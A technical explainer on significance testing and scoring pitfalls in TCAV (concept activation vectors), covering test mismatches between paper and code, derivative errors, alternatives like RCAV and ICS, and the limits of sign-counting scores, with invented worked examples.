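# Statistical pitfalls in TCAV significance testing

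## How a TCAV score is computed and tested

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for finding out what a trained neural network responds to. An image classifier computes with pixel values and the activations of its internal units, few of which correspond to anything people have a word for. With TCAV, a user picks a concept such as "striped", supplies pictures that show it, and measures whether shifting the network's internal state slightly toward that concept raises the output for a class such as "zebra". The result is a score between 0 and 1. The score is paired with a significance test because the procedure returns a score even for pictures with nothing in common.

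*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV and applied it to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Some findings were unsurprising, such as the relevance of red to fire engines. Others were claims about bias, such as the concept "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron". The significance test matters because a spurious score in a case like that amounts to a false report of bias.

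### From pictures to a direction

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of d numbers defines a point in d-dimensional space, and in an image network d is often very large. For example, a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 activations when flattened into one list.

The user first chooses a layer. Kim and colleagues found that a simple classifier could pick out colours from the activations of every layer, but objects and people more easily from those of later layers. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found it impractical to analyse every layer of a large network, so they concentrated on those near the output, where they expected the activations to be more relevant to the prediction.

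TCAV then needs three sets of images. The concept set holds n pictures of striped things, the random set holds N pictures chosen without regard to stripes, and the class images are m pictures of zebras, which are used only after the direction has been found. Concept sets tend to be small because somebody has to collect or label them, while random pictures take almost no effort to gather. For one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

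The user runs the concept set and the random set through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier finds a hyperplane, a flat boundary with most of the striped pictures on one side and most of the random ones on the other. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v here, is the vector of length 1 that is at right angles to this boundary and points to the striped side.

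Several kinds of classifier can produce a concept activation vector, and the vectors they produce are not identical. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) report that the original TCAV implementation offers logistic regression but defaults to a linear support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. The support vector machine comes from the Python library scikit-learn, whose *SGDClassifier* reference page confirms that the default is hinge loss, the loss that defines this kind of classifier.

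The meaning of the vector depends on the contrast set as much as on the concept set. In many of their experiments, including the comparison of textures for zebras, Kim and colleagues replaced the random pictures with examples of competing concepts, so that the vector for stripes separated striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. They call this a relative CAV. Everything below concerns ordinary CAVs, which use random pictures as the contrast set.

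### Sensitivity and the score

Write a for the activations that a class image x produces at the chosen layer, and h(a) for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of the class, the raw number that the network later converts into a probability. The sensitivity of the class to the concept at x is the directional derivative of h along the CAV:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

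The middle expression describes how fast the logit changes when the activations move a tiny distance ε toward the concept. Software computes this rate with the right-hand expression. The gradient ∇h(a) is a list of d numbers, one per activation, each giving the rate at which the logit changes as that activation grows. The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the products.

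Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV for stripes is v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient at one zebra picture is (3, −1), then S(x) = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so a step toward stripes raises the zebra logit. If the gradient at another picture is (0.5, −1), then S(x) = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the same step lowers the logit.

The TCAV score T is the fraction of class images with a positive sensitivity:

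T = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / m

A score of 0.9 means a small step toward stripes raises the zebra logit in nine out of ten zebra pictures. The score doesn't measure how much the logit rises. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use the magnitudes instead, but they chose the signs because the result is easy to interpret across a whole class.

The score also depends on which random pictures the classifier was trained on. A fresh random set slightly changes the classifier's boundary, which changes the vector and possibly T. From here on, a run means training one CAV with a fresh random set and computing the score from it, and R is the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a practitioner may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another.

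### What a significance test does

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which for TCAV is some version of "the concept has no effect on the class". The null distribution is the distribution of scores expected if that hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is easy to misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

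An analyst calls a result significant when its p-value falls below a chosen level, often 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive. At a level of 0.05, a test with correct p-values produces false positives in 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true.

The t-test compares a mean with a fixed value, or two means with each other, and asks whether the gap is larger than ordinary scatter would explain. For R scores with mean T̄ and standard deviation s, set against the fixed value 0.5, the test statistic is

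t = (T̄ − 0.5) / (s / √R)

The denominator of t, the standard error, shrinks as the number of runs grows. The further t is from zero, the smaller the p-value. A two-sided test counts deviations in both directions, so a concept that pushes the network away from the class can also be significant. The test assumes that the R scores are independent, but they are not because the runs share a concept set, and this makes the test unreliable.

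### The test in the paper and the test in the code

Kim and colleagues warn that "using a randomly chosen set of images will still produce a CAV." This is because when a layer has far more activations than there are images, a hyperplane can nearly always separate two small groups of images, whatever they contain. They therefore trained the CAV many times, "typically 500", each time against a new batch of random examples, reasoning that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores. They then ran a two-sided t-test of those scores against the null hypothesis of a TCAV score of 0.5.

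The TCAV paper applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses, m (unrelated to the number of class images above). It sets m to 2, so with a starting level of 0.05, a result must reach p < 0.025. The paper does not identify the two hypotheses, and two is a small number for a study that covers many concepts and layers.

The evidence that this test worked came from one example. In one GoogLeNet layer, the "dotted" concept scored high for zebras, and the test rejected it. Among the results that passed the test, "striped" was always the most important concept. This is encouraging, but the experimenters already knew that zebras are striped, and one correct rejection doesn't show how often the test passes concepts it should reject.

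The software released with the paper runs a different test. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, uses a two-sample t-test to compare the scores from the concept's runs with the scores of random CAVs, and it does not compare either group with 0.5. A random CAV comes from training the classifier to separate one random set from another, so its direction represents no concept and its score is a baseline for what the procedure yields without one.

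Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) called the mismatch "a slight inconsistency" in a footnote to *Best of both worlds*. They followed the code after consulting the original authors, two of whom also co-wrote the new paper. Both versions still circulate. The slides for the University of Würzburg's *lecture 9* describe 500 runs and a null hypothesis of 0.5, while Nicolson and colleagues attribute the comparison with random data to the 2018 paper itself.

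The one-sample and two-sample tests have the same expected baseline of 0.5. Swapping the labels of two random sets reverses the CAV, which flips the sign of every S(x) and changes T to 1 − T (leaving aside images where S(x) is exactly zero). Either random set could equally well be labelled the "concept", so random scores fall above and below 0.5 equally often and average 0.5 in the long run. But single random scores can land far from 0.5, and only the two-sample test accounts for that scatter. The one-sample test uses the spread of the concept's own scores and treats 0.5 as known exactly.

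Nicolson and colleagues give the clearest account of the second version. They keep the concept set fixed and draw a new random set for each run, training 30 CAVs per concept by default. Random CAVs are trained on pairs of random sets. They then use a two-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, to test whether the mean concept score equals the mean random score. To reduce false discoveries, they require p < 0.01 rather than the usual 0.05. They call the mean score of the random CAVs "the null" and interpret every concept score relative to it. In their experiments it was often very close to 0.5, as expected from the symmetry argument.

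### What the software does by default

Few users write the significance test themselves, so the defaults in the TCAV repository matter. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded in spring 2025 that the repository had last changed in July 2024. The function `plot_results()` uses a significance level of 0.05 and does not correct for the number of concepts or layers. It uses the default Student's t-test, which assumes equal variances in the two groups. That assumption is doubtful because random CAVs usually vary more than CAVs that share a concept set. If a concept fails the test, the function replaces its bar in the chart with an asterisk, so the chart does not show its score.

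The user chooses the number of runs. The example on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, uses two random experiments, presumably to keep the demonstration quick. The paper typically used 500.

The official code also departs from the paper one step earlier, by differentiating the class's cross-entropy loss instead of its logit, according to *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the documentation of PyTorch Concepts, a separate library that follows the paper's definition. The negative of that loss is the logarithm of the class probability, which depends on the logits of all the classes. As an invented example, suppose the network gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for zebra and 0.4 for tiger, and a step toward stripes raises the zebra logit at a rate of 1 and the tiger logit at a rate of 3. The paper's sensitivity is 1, so the picture counts toward T. The code's sensitivity is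 1 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = −0.8, because the tiger logit rises faster than the zebra logit, so the picture counts against T.

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, has its own TCAV implementation. Its source code shows that the TCAV class returns the share of positive sensitivities and a second score based on magnitude, and leaves significance testing to the user. The documentation in that file defines the magnitude score as the proportion of the total that is positive, but the code returns the plain average of the sensitivities.

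Captum's tutorial *TCAV NLP* tests whether positive adjectives matter to a classifier of film reviews. It trains five more classifiers, each separating the adjectives from a different set of neutral text. Each of the five yields one score for the adjectives and one for the neutral text, and a t-test compares the two groups of five scores at a significance level of 0.05.

The neutral scores add no new information, so they do not work as a control group. When a classifier separates only two groups, Captum uses its weight vector for one group and the same vector with the sign reversed for the other. The neutral score is therefore 1 − T, again leaving aside sensitivities of exactly zero. This makes the gap between the two means twice the distance from T̄ to 0.5 and gives the two groups the same spread, so the resulting t is √2 times the t of the one-sample test against 0.5. The tutorial's procedure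 is in effect the paper's test with every run counted twice. With five runs, it would give a false positive about 18% of the time at a nominal level of 5%, even if the scores were independent and normally distributed around 0.5. The tutorial also uses only three sentences as class images, so T can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

### One run from sensitivities to p-value

The numbers in this example are invented. A user has m = 10 zebra pictures and trains a first CAV for stripes. The ten sensitivities are 0.8, 0.3, −0.2, 1.1, 0.05, 0.6, −0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. Eight are positive, so T = 0.8. The picture with a sensitivity of 0.05 counts as much as the one with 1.1.

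The user does four more runs with fresh random sets, for a total of R = 5. The scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.084. The user also trains five random CAVs and scores them on the same ten pictures. Those scores are 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.207.

For the paper's test, the standard error is 0.084 / √5 = 0.037, and t = (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.037 = 7.5. For the comparison with random CAVs, the means differ by 0.78 − 0.46 = 0.32. The standard error of this difference combines both variances, √(0.007/5 + 0.043/5) = 0.1, so t = 3.2. Converting t to a p-value also requires the degrees of freedom, which increase with the amount of data and determine how surprising a given t is. Student's test and Welch's test give the same t here because the groups are the same size, but Welch's test uses fewer degrees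 of freedom when the variances differ.

| Test | t | Degrees of freedom | p-value | Level | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against 0.5, as in the 2018 paper | 7.5 | 4 | 0.0017 | 0.025 | yes |
| Against random CAVs, Student's t-test, as in the released code | 3.2 | 8 | 0.013 | 0.05 | yes |
| Against random CAVs, Welch's t-test with the stricter level | 3.2 | 5.3 | 0.022 | 0.01 | no |
| Against the mirrored scores 1 − T, as in the Captum tutorial | 10.6 | 8 | 0.000006 | 0.05 | yes |

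The concept scores are identical in all four rows, but the p-values differ by a factor of several thousand, and one verdict differs from the others. Most of the gap comes from the random CAVs, whose scatter accounts for 86% of the variance in the two middle rows and is not included in the other two.

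## Errors from using a derivative at a single point

The sensitivity S(x) is the slope of the class output along the CAV at x. People who ask whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier usually have a larger change in mind, such as removing the stripes from the photograph. Multiplying the slope by the length of the step would give the effect of that larger change if the output were linear along the CAV, but the layers above the chosen one are usually nonlinear, so the slope can change along the way.

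*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) measured larger changes of this kind in text. Crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews to change only one aspect, such as the food. A classifier then predicted a rating from one to five stars for each version. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model, by 1.90 stars on average, while changing it from bad to unmentioned raised it by 1.00. The raw TCAV derivative is the same for both edits because it contains no information about how far the concept moves. It predicted the effects less well than a simple baseline, which finds a different review with the desired aspects and takes the difference between the two predictions. The baseline had an advantage because it received the target value of the concept, but a derivative could not use that information anyway.

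### When the slope gets the size or the sign wrong

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which a derivative misstates the size of an effect. To apply it to TCAV, let z be the amount of stripe in the activations, from 0 to 1, and suppose the class output is 1 − e^(−5z). Removing the stripes from an input at z = 1 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. The slope at z = 1 is only 5e^(−5), or about 0.034, so it understates the effect by a factor of about 30.

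In gradient saturation, the derivative is small because the output has flattened, even though the concept contributed a lot to reaching that level. Saturation of the score, where T is near 0 or 1, is a different problem. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high derivative is also ambiguous, since a step along the CAV might raise a prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

The slope of a class probability shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is the slope of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. The original definition of S(x) avoids this by using the logit. The released code differentiates the loss, which multiplies the sensitivities by 1 − p, so they also shrink as confidence grows. Hidden layers can also flatten, and then the logit has the same problem.

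Gradient saturation alone does not necessarily distort T. In the example above, the slope is tiny but positive everywhere, so the picture is still counted correctly. T goes wrong when the slope changes sign. Suppose, as an invented example, that the class output is 2z − z², which is highest at a moderate amount of the concept. At z = 0.5 the slope is 1, so the picture counts toward T. If the slope stayed constant, a step of length 2 would raise the output by 2, but the step actually lowers it by 2, from 0.75 to −1.25.

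Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attribution patching in language models. This method estimates the effect of replacing a component's activations by multiplying the gradient by the change in those activations, which is the same calculation as S(x) but with a step of realistic length. They compared the estimates with the effects of actually replacing the activations. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2, the estimate for one component was too small by a factor of 4.4, which moved that component from 7th to 27th in the ranking.

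Their analysis carries over to TCAV. For a step of length δ along the CAV,

h(a + δv) − h(a) = δ S(x) + ½ δ² (vᵀHv) + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h and vᵀHv is the curvature along the CAV. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the slope term. When the ratio is near or above 1, curvature can change the size of the effect substantially or even reverse its sign. In the invented example the ratio is 2, and the sign does reverse.

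The ratio is less useful for the image classifiers in the TCAV paper. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the logit is made almost entirely of linear pieces joined at kinks. Its curvature is zero nearly everywhere, so the ratio can be zero even when a kink lies just ahead and the slope badly mispredicts how the logit will change.

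### Two approximations

S(x) approximates the concept as one straight direction in activation space, the same for every image, and the later layers as linear near the image's activations. Either approximation can fail while the other holds. For example, if adding stripes moves a horse's activations in one direction and a sofa's in another, a single CAV is wrong for at least one of them, even if the output is measured accurately. Taking a finite step removes the need to treat the later layers as linear, but it still relies on the same concept direction for every image.

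*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) drops TCAV's assumption that a concept is a linear function of the activations, so the concept's direction can differ between images. It still measures the effect of a small change.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, constructed a case in which the derivatives had the wrong sign. They wrote the word "dog" on pictures of dogs and "cat" on pictures of cats, then trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to tell the two animals apart. No dog in the training data had the caption "cat", so that caption should lower the network's dog output. They tested the network on pictures of cats and dogs, half of which had the wrong caption. At the fifth layer, the derivative of the dog output toward the concept "caption cat" was positive for every picture, which corresponds to T = 1.

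They got similar results when they replaced the linear concept classifier with a nonlinear one. This suggests that the straight direction was not the main problem, and they blame the local approximation of the later layers. That is plausible, but they did not report a finite step along the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show that a finite step would have given the right sign. Also, their concept examples were captions on images with shuffled pixels, and the direction learned from those may not match the effect of a caption on a real photograph.

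### RCAV: a step of fixed length

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced the derivative with a finite change. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), takes the activations a of an image, moves them a fixed distance δ along the CAV, runs the rest of the network, and compares the class probability with the original one:

s(x) = p(a + δv) − p(a)

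Here p(a) is the softmax probability of the class, computed from all the logits. The calculation does not need the classifier's gradient. To summarise a whole class, RCAV takes the share of images with s(x) ≥ 0 and subtracts 0.5. It also replaces the t-test with a permutation test.

Pfau and colleagues checked the image-level scores on images for which they knew a concept's true effect. They increased the contrast of only the cancerous tissue in CAMELYON16, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, so that a network could learn to use contrast as a shortcut. They trained Inception V3 on these images, then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed.

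The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. RCAV's scores had a τ of 0.85 with the true effects, while TCAV's derivatives had a τ of −0.09, which is indistinguishable from chance. RCAV ordered 92% of image pairs correctly and TCAV 45%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those results are for the layer where TCAV did worst. The table shows the other layers that Pfau and colleagues tested, from early to late. The last two columns show how well a single direction fits each concept.

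| Layer | Pairs in right order, RCAV (contrast) | Pairs in right order, TCAV (contrast) | Single-direction fit, contrast | Single-direction fit, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% | 50% | 24% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% | 37% | 40% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% | 80% | 40% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% | 84% | 44% |

RCAV was better than TCAV in every layer, but the finite step may not be the main reason. Pfau and colleagues also varied the step length in the earliest of these layers. The average change in probability was 0.00002 for a step of 0.1, 0.0002 for a step of 1 and 0.002 for a step of 10. The change is proportional to the step length, so using a step of 0.1 is almost the same as using a derivative. RCAV still ordered 81% of pairs correctly with a step of 0.1, compared with 94% for a step of 10 in the same set of runs. Most of RCAV's lead over TCAV's 45% must therefore come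 from something other than the finite step.

One possible explanation is the choice of output. The true effect in this benchmark is a change in probability, which RCAV also measures. TCAV's definition uses the logit, whose derivative omits the factor p(1 − p) and so doesn't reflect how hard it is to move a confident prediction. Pfau and colleagues also describe TCAV's scoring function as "cosine similarity" in one comparison. If they meant this literally, their version of TCAV also discarded the gradient's length, and with it much of the information needed to rank images. A fairer test of the finite step would compare it with the derivative of the probability.

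RCAV did less well on textured Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes whose surfaces Pfau and colleagues replaced with patterns. In the training data, T-shirts had spirals and another class had zigzags. In the test data, the researchers blended the patterns, for example by making a spiral T-shirt 10% zigzag, and recorded the change in the prediction. RCAV ordered 64% of pairs correctly and TCAV 53%. But RCAV worked best in two neighbouring layers and found nothing in the others.

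Pfau and colleagues explain the weaker result with a singular-value analysis. For each image, they subtracted the activations of the altered version from those of the original, and stacked these differences as the rows of a matrix. If the concept always moved the activations in the same direction, every row would be a multiple of one vector. A singular value decomposition finds the single direction that best fits all the rows, and thus puts a limit on how well any CAV can do. The fit was 24% to 44% for textures, but reached 84% for contrast. (The formula in the paper gives the share that the direction leaves unexplained, so the percentages are presumably one minus that value.)

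This is good evidence that textures do not correspond to one straight direction in this network, and taking a finite step does not fix that problem. But the fit does not fully explain how well RCAV orders pairs. For contrast, RCAV ordered 89% of pairs correctly in the layer with the worst fit, 37%, and did slightly worse in a layer with a fit of 80%.

### ICS: adding up the slopes from a baseline

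RCAV moves forward from the image, which doesn't always help with gradient saturation. In the example with output 1 − e^(−5z), a further step of 1 from z = 1 raises the output by only 0.007. Measuring how much the stripes contributed requires going back to a point without them.

Schrouff and colleagues do this with Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). They adapted integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from an uninformative baseline to the actual input. If a is the activation vector of the image and a′ that of the baseline, then

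ICS(x) = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt

where h now stands for the class probability. The bracket is the distance between the image and the baseline along the CAV. The integral is the average slope along the CAV, taken over all the points on the straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to the image (t = 1). In the one-dimensional example, with z = 0 as the baseline, the distance is 1 and the average slope is 0.993, so ICS recovers the whole effect.

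The baseline can be the activations of a black or white image, of noise, or of an average image. Schrouff and colleagues also propose a concept-forgetting baseline, which subtracts some of the concept from the image's own activations:

a′ = a − λv, with λ > 0

This makes the integral easy to solve. Because v has length 1, the bracket equals λ. The path runs exactly along the CAV, so the average slope is the total change divided by the distance, [h(a) − h(a − λv)] / λ. Multiplying the two gives

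ICS(x) = h(a) − h(a − λv)

The result is the change in probability from removing a fixed amount of the concept. Computing it takes two runs through the later layers and no gradients. RCAV's score is the same except that it adds the concept instead of removing it. In a related version, the concept-occluding baseline, the size of the step depends on the image because the activations are moved to the decision boundary of the concept classifier.

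Other baselines give ICS a different meaning. If the user chooses the baseline without reference to the CAV, reversing v changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product the same. The score for "striped" is then equal to the score for its exact opposite. Schrouff and colleagues' formula for the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline at which the network is undecided, makes this visible:

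ICS(x) = cos²(v, w) × (p − 0.5)

Here w is the vector of weights in the last layer, and cos(v, w) measures how closely the CAV v aligns with w. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a concept that points away from the class gets a positive score whenever p is above 0.5. Squaring also penalises inaccurate CAVs. At p = 0.9, an alignment of 0.5 gives a score of 0.1, while one of 0.1 gives 0.004.

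Other papers also combine TCAV with integrated gradients. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (Obadic, Levering et al., 2024) uses integrated gradients instead of plain gradients to study predictions of income and liveability from aerial images, with a black image as the baseline. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi et al., 2024) integrates from activations of zero in 300 steps, then weights the result by how strongly each channel of the layer responds to the concept. It keeps only positive contributions, so its score cannot show that a concept counts against a class.

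Integration can still miss an effect if the path runs through flat regions. *IG2* (2024) illustrates this with the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the point (3, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Both inputs grow together along the straight path, so x₁ is always the larger term and x₂ gets no credit. Yet if x₁ fell to 0, the output would fall only from 3 to 2 because of x₂. An exact integral would reproduce the true change, but a numerical approximation can leave a large error. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, integrated gradients with ten points reduced the error of attribution patching from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on a name-completion task, but only from 52% to 41% for a Gemma model on factual recall.

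### Choosing a step that stays within the data

Both finite-step scores need a step length, which the definition of a CAV does not provide. Pfau and colleagues use a step length of 10 and recommend choosing one that produces changes in probability between 0.001 and 0.1. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small λ makes every ICS score small, while a large λ changes predictions so much that every direction seems relevant. They leave tuning λ to future work.

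A long step can also produce activations that no real image would cause. Schrouff and colleagues note that a concept-forgetting baseline may not correspond to any possible input. When they did find an image whose activations reversed the concept classifier's answer, the image looked identical to the original and the network's prediction stayed the same.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, adapted TCAV's sensitivity to check language models for bias. For each input, they first remove the activations' component along the concept direction, so that every input starts from the same neutral point. They then move the activations along that direction from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, on a scale that matches the range of concept strength the model shows on validation data. The sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to the outputs.

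In a simulated credit-scoring task, changing the stated gender in the prompt altered the predictions of Llama 3.1 by less than 1%, while the steering method gave a sensitivity of 5%. Cyberey and colleagues did not compare the steering method with the plain derivative, so the contribution of the finite steps is unknown. A fitted line can also hide a curve. Between z = 0 and z = 2, the output 2z − z² rises and then falls by the same amount, so a line fitted over that range has a slope of zero.

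The choice of direction remains a source of error. Cyberey and colleagues computed two directions for race from different datasets and measured how each affected a legal language model's simulated convictions. The sensitivity was 19.7 percentage points with one and 4.6 with the other, though the directions came from different layers and had different scales.

Several studies question the use of a straight direction. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), the best direction for steering a model differed substantially between regions of activation space. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight and curved paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Curved paths that followed the model's usual activations produced outputs close to its normal ones, while straight paths produced outputs far from normal.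 *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this as a gradual loss of validity, in which later layers process activations less reliably as a step takes them further from their usual range.

A method from *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both of TCAV's approximations. It learns a curve γ that the activations follow as a concept becomes stronger, finds the image's position z on that curve, and moves the activations by

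γ(z + δ) − γ(z)

If the curve is a straight line, the displacement is the same vector for every image, as with a CAV. Otherwise its direction depends on where the image starts. The method was designed for steering image generators, but the displacement could replace δv in RCAV's score. A significance test would then have to account for errors in the learned curve as well as the choice of step.

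## What is lost by counting only positive derivatives

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity S(x), so even when every sensitivity is accurate, a large positive derivative counts the same as a tiny one. This definition of the score is still standard, and *E-TCAV* (2026), which proposes a more efficient version of the method, keeps it unchanged.

### Different effects, same score

Suppose a user tests several concepts in one layer on the same 100 zebra pictures. For "striped", the derivative is 2 in 95 pictures and −2 in the other five. For "grassy", the derivative in each picture has the same sign as for "striped" but is a thousand times smaller, 0.002 or −0.002. Both concepts score 0.95.

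For "fenced", the derivative is 0.01 in 90 pictures and −3 in the other ten. The score is 0.9 because 90 of the 100 derivatives are positive, even though the average derivative is −0.29.

The significance test can't distinguish "striped" from "grassy" either, because it uses only the scores. If the two concepts' derivatives have matching signs in every run, their p-values are identical.

A score of 0.9 for "fenced" means only that a small step toward fences raises the logit in 90% of zebra pictures. It misleads when people take it as a measure of importance, which the literature encourages them to do. Kim and colleagues present TCAV as a measure of how important a concept is to a classification, and Captum's tutorial states that a higher score means a more important concept.

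### When the derivative is zero

An image counts toward T only if S(x) > 0, so a derivative of exactly zero has the same effect on the score as a negative one. Suppose a step toward "blurred" does not change the zebra logit for any of the 100 images. All 100 derivatives are then zero, and T = 0. On the usual reading, given by Wenkmann and Garreau, 0.5 means no consistent effect and a low score means a strong negative effect. The PyTorch Concepts documentation describes scores far from 0.5 as a sign that the concept is relevant. Under either interpretation, a concept with no effect would appear maximally relevant.

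Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, expect a score of 0.5 from a model that is insensitive to a concept, but the score can also be 0, depending on why the derivative is zero. If the gradient is perpendicular to the concept's true direction, the trained CAV will still be slightly off that direction, so S(x) will be a tiny positive or negative number that depends on the random set. Over many runs the score then averages about 0.5, provided the errors are equally likely to go either way. If the gradient itself is zero, S(x) is zero for every CAV and the score is 0 in every run.

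A network of ReLU units can have a gradient of exactly zero. This happens when an image switches off every unit in some later layer, so that small changes in earlier layers do not affect the output. It is presumably rare in large image classifiers, which have many units per layer, and more likely in small networks.

Even a few images with zero gradient shift the baseline. In another hypothetical example, the derivative along the CAV is positive for 36 of 100 images, negative for 24 and zero for 40. The score is 0.36, which suggests a negative effect, although positive derivatives outnumber negative ones by three to two. Reversing the CAV gives 0.24 instead of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Because a random CAV is equally likely to point in either direction, random scores average 0.3 in the long run, and a t-test against 0.5 can reject the null hypothesis for a concept that behaves just like a random one.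 Comparing the concept with random CAVs avoids this particular error because the zero gradients lower both scores.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) also criticise the original score for treating zero and negative derivatives alike. Their smooth replacement for the count gives an image with a zero gradient a neutral value of 1/2. Using 1/2 for such images in the ordinary count would raise the score in the example to (36 + 20)/100 = 0.56 and bring the average of the random CAVs back to 0.5.

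### Why TCAV uses the sign

Kim and colleagues said they chose a count of signs because it is easy to read. The count also doesn't require knowing the scale of S(x), which Schrouff and colleagues point out is unknown in advance.

The scale of S(x) is arbitrary. If we multiply all the activations in one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and divide the weights that the next layer applies to them by 10, the network gives the same output for every image, but S(x) in that layer is a tenth of what it was. A derivative of 2 in one layer and 0.2 in another is therefore no evidence that the concept matters more in the first. The rescaling does not change the signs of the derivatives, so T stays the same. T is also robust to outliers, since a single image can change it by at most 1/m, however extreme its derivative.

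These are good reasons not to compare raw derivatives between layers or networks, but weaker reasons to discard magnitudes within one layer. "Striped" and "grassy" are both unit vectors in the same space, and both sets of derivatives are of the same logit. Rescaling the layer therefore changes both sets by the same factor and leaves the ratio of a thousand between them unchanged.

Even within a layer, comparing derivatives can mislead because images can vary much more along one CAV than along another. If images typically differ by 10 units in grassiness but only by 0.1 in stripes, a realistic change in grass moves the logit by 0.02 and one in stripes moves it by 0.2. The effect of stripes is then 10 times that of grass, although the derivatives differ by a factor of 1,000.

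### The ceiling on the score

Once a concept has a positive derivative in every class image, T saturates at 1, and a stronger effect cannot raise it. Two concepts that score 1 in every run are tied, and they also get the same p-value. In the one-sample test against 0.5, t cannot even be computed for them, because the standard deviation of each concept's scores is zero.

Schrouff and colleagues encountered this problem with the class "basketball", using 100 basketball pictures and the last layer of the image classifier EfficientNet-B3. Their concepts included the ball, hoop, floor and jersey. They added perceived gender and race because Kim and colleagues had reported signs of racial bias for this class.

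The four game concepts (ball, hoop, floor and jersey) all had TCAV scores of 1, while gender scored 0.85 and race 0.91. Someone reading those scores as importance would conclude that race matters nearly as much as the ball. The paper's own Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which adds up slopes from a baseline, gave the ball the largest average effect, followed by the hoop, and then the floor and the jersey. The ICS scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels.

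Schrouff and colleagues also tried a few hand-picked images "with strong minority attributes", which the network classified correctly, but they caution that this does not prove the model unbiased. The linear classifier behind the CAV was about 99% accurate for the game concepts and 94% for gender, but only 75% for race. A poorly estimated direction tends to lower ICS, so the result for race could reflect a bad CAV as much as a fair model. ICS also differs from TCAV in ways other than keeping the magnitude, so the experiment does not show how much of the disagreement comes from counting signs.

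The same thing can happen with low TCAV scores. For zebras, "dotted" scored 0.176 and "zigzagged" 0.0002, both significantly low, which is usually read to mean that these patterns count against the class. But their ICS scores overlapped with those of the shuffled CAVs, which is consistent with derivatives that are nearly always negative but too small to matter.

### Scores that keep the magnitude

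The simplest substitute is the mean derivative, the sum of S(x) over the class images divided by m. The table applies it and two other substitutes to the invented concepts, along with "dusty", which has strong effects in both directions.

| Concept | Derivatives in 100 pictures | T | Mean derivative | Positive share of total magnitude | Mean of tanh S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 2 in 95, −2 in 5 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
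| grassy | 0.002 in 95, −0.002 in 5 | 0.95 | 0.0018 | 0.95 | 0.0018 |
| fenced | 0.01 in 90, −3 in 10 | 0.90 | −0.29 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| blurred | 0 in 100 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| dusty | 2 in 50, −2 in 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

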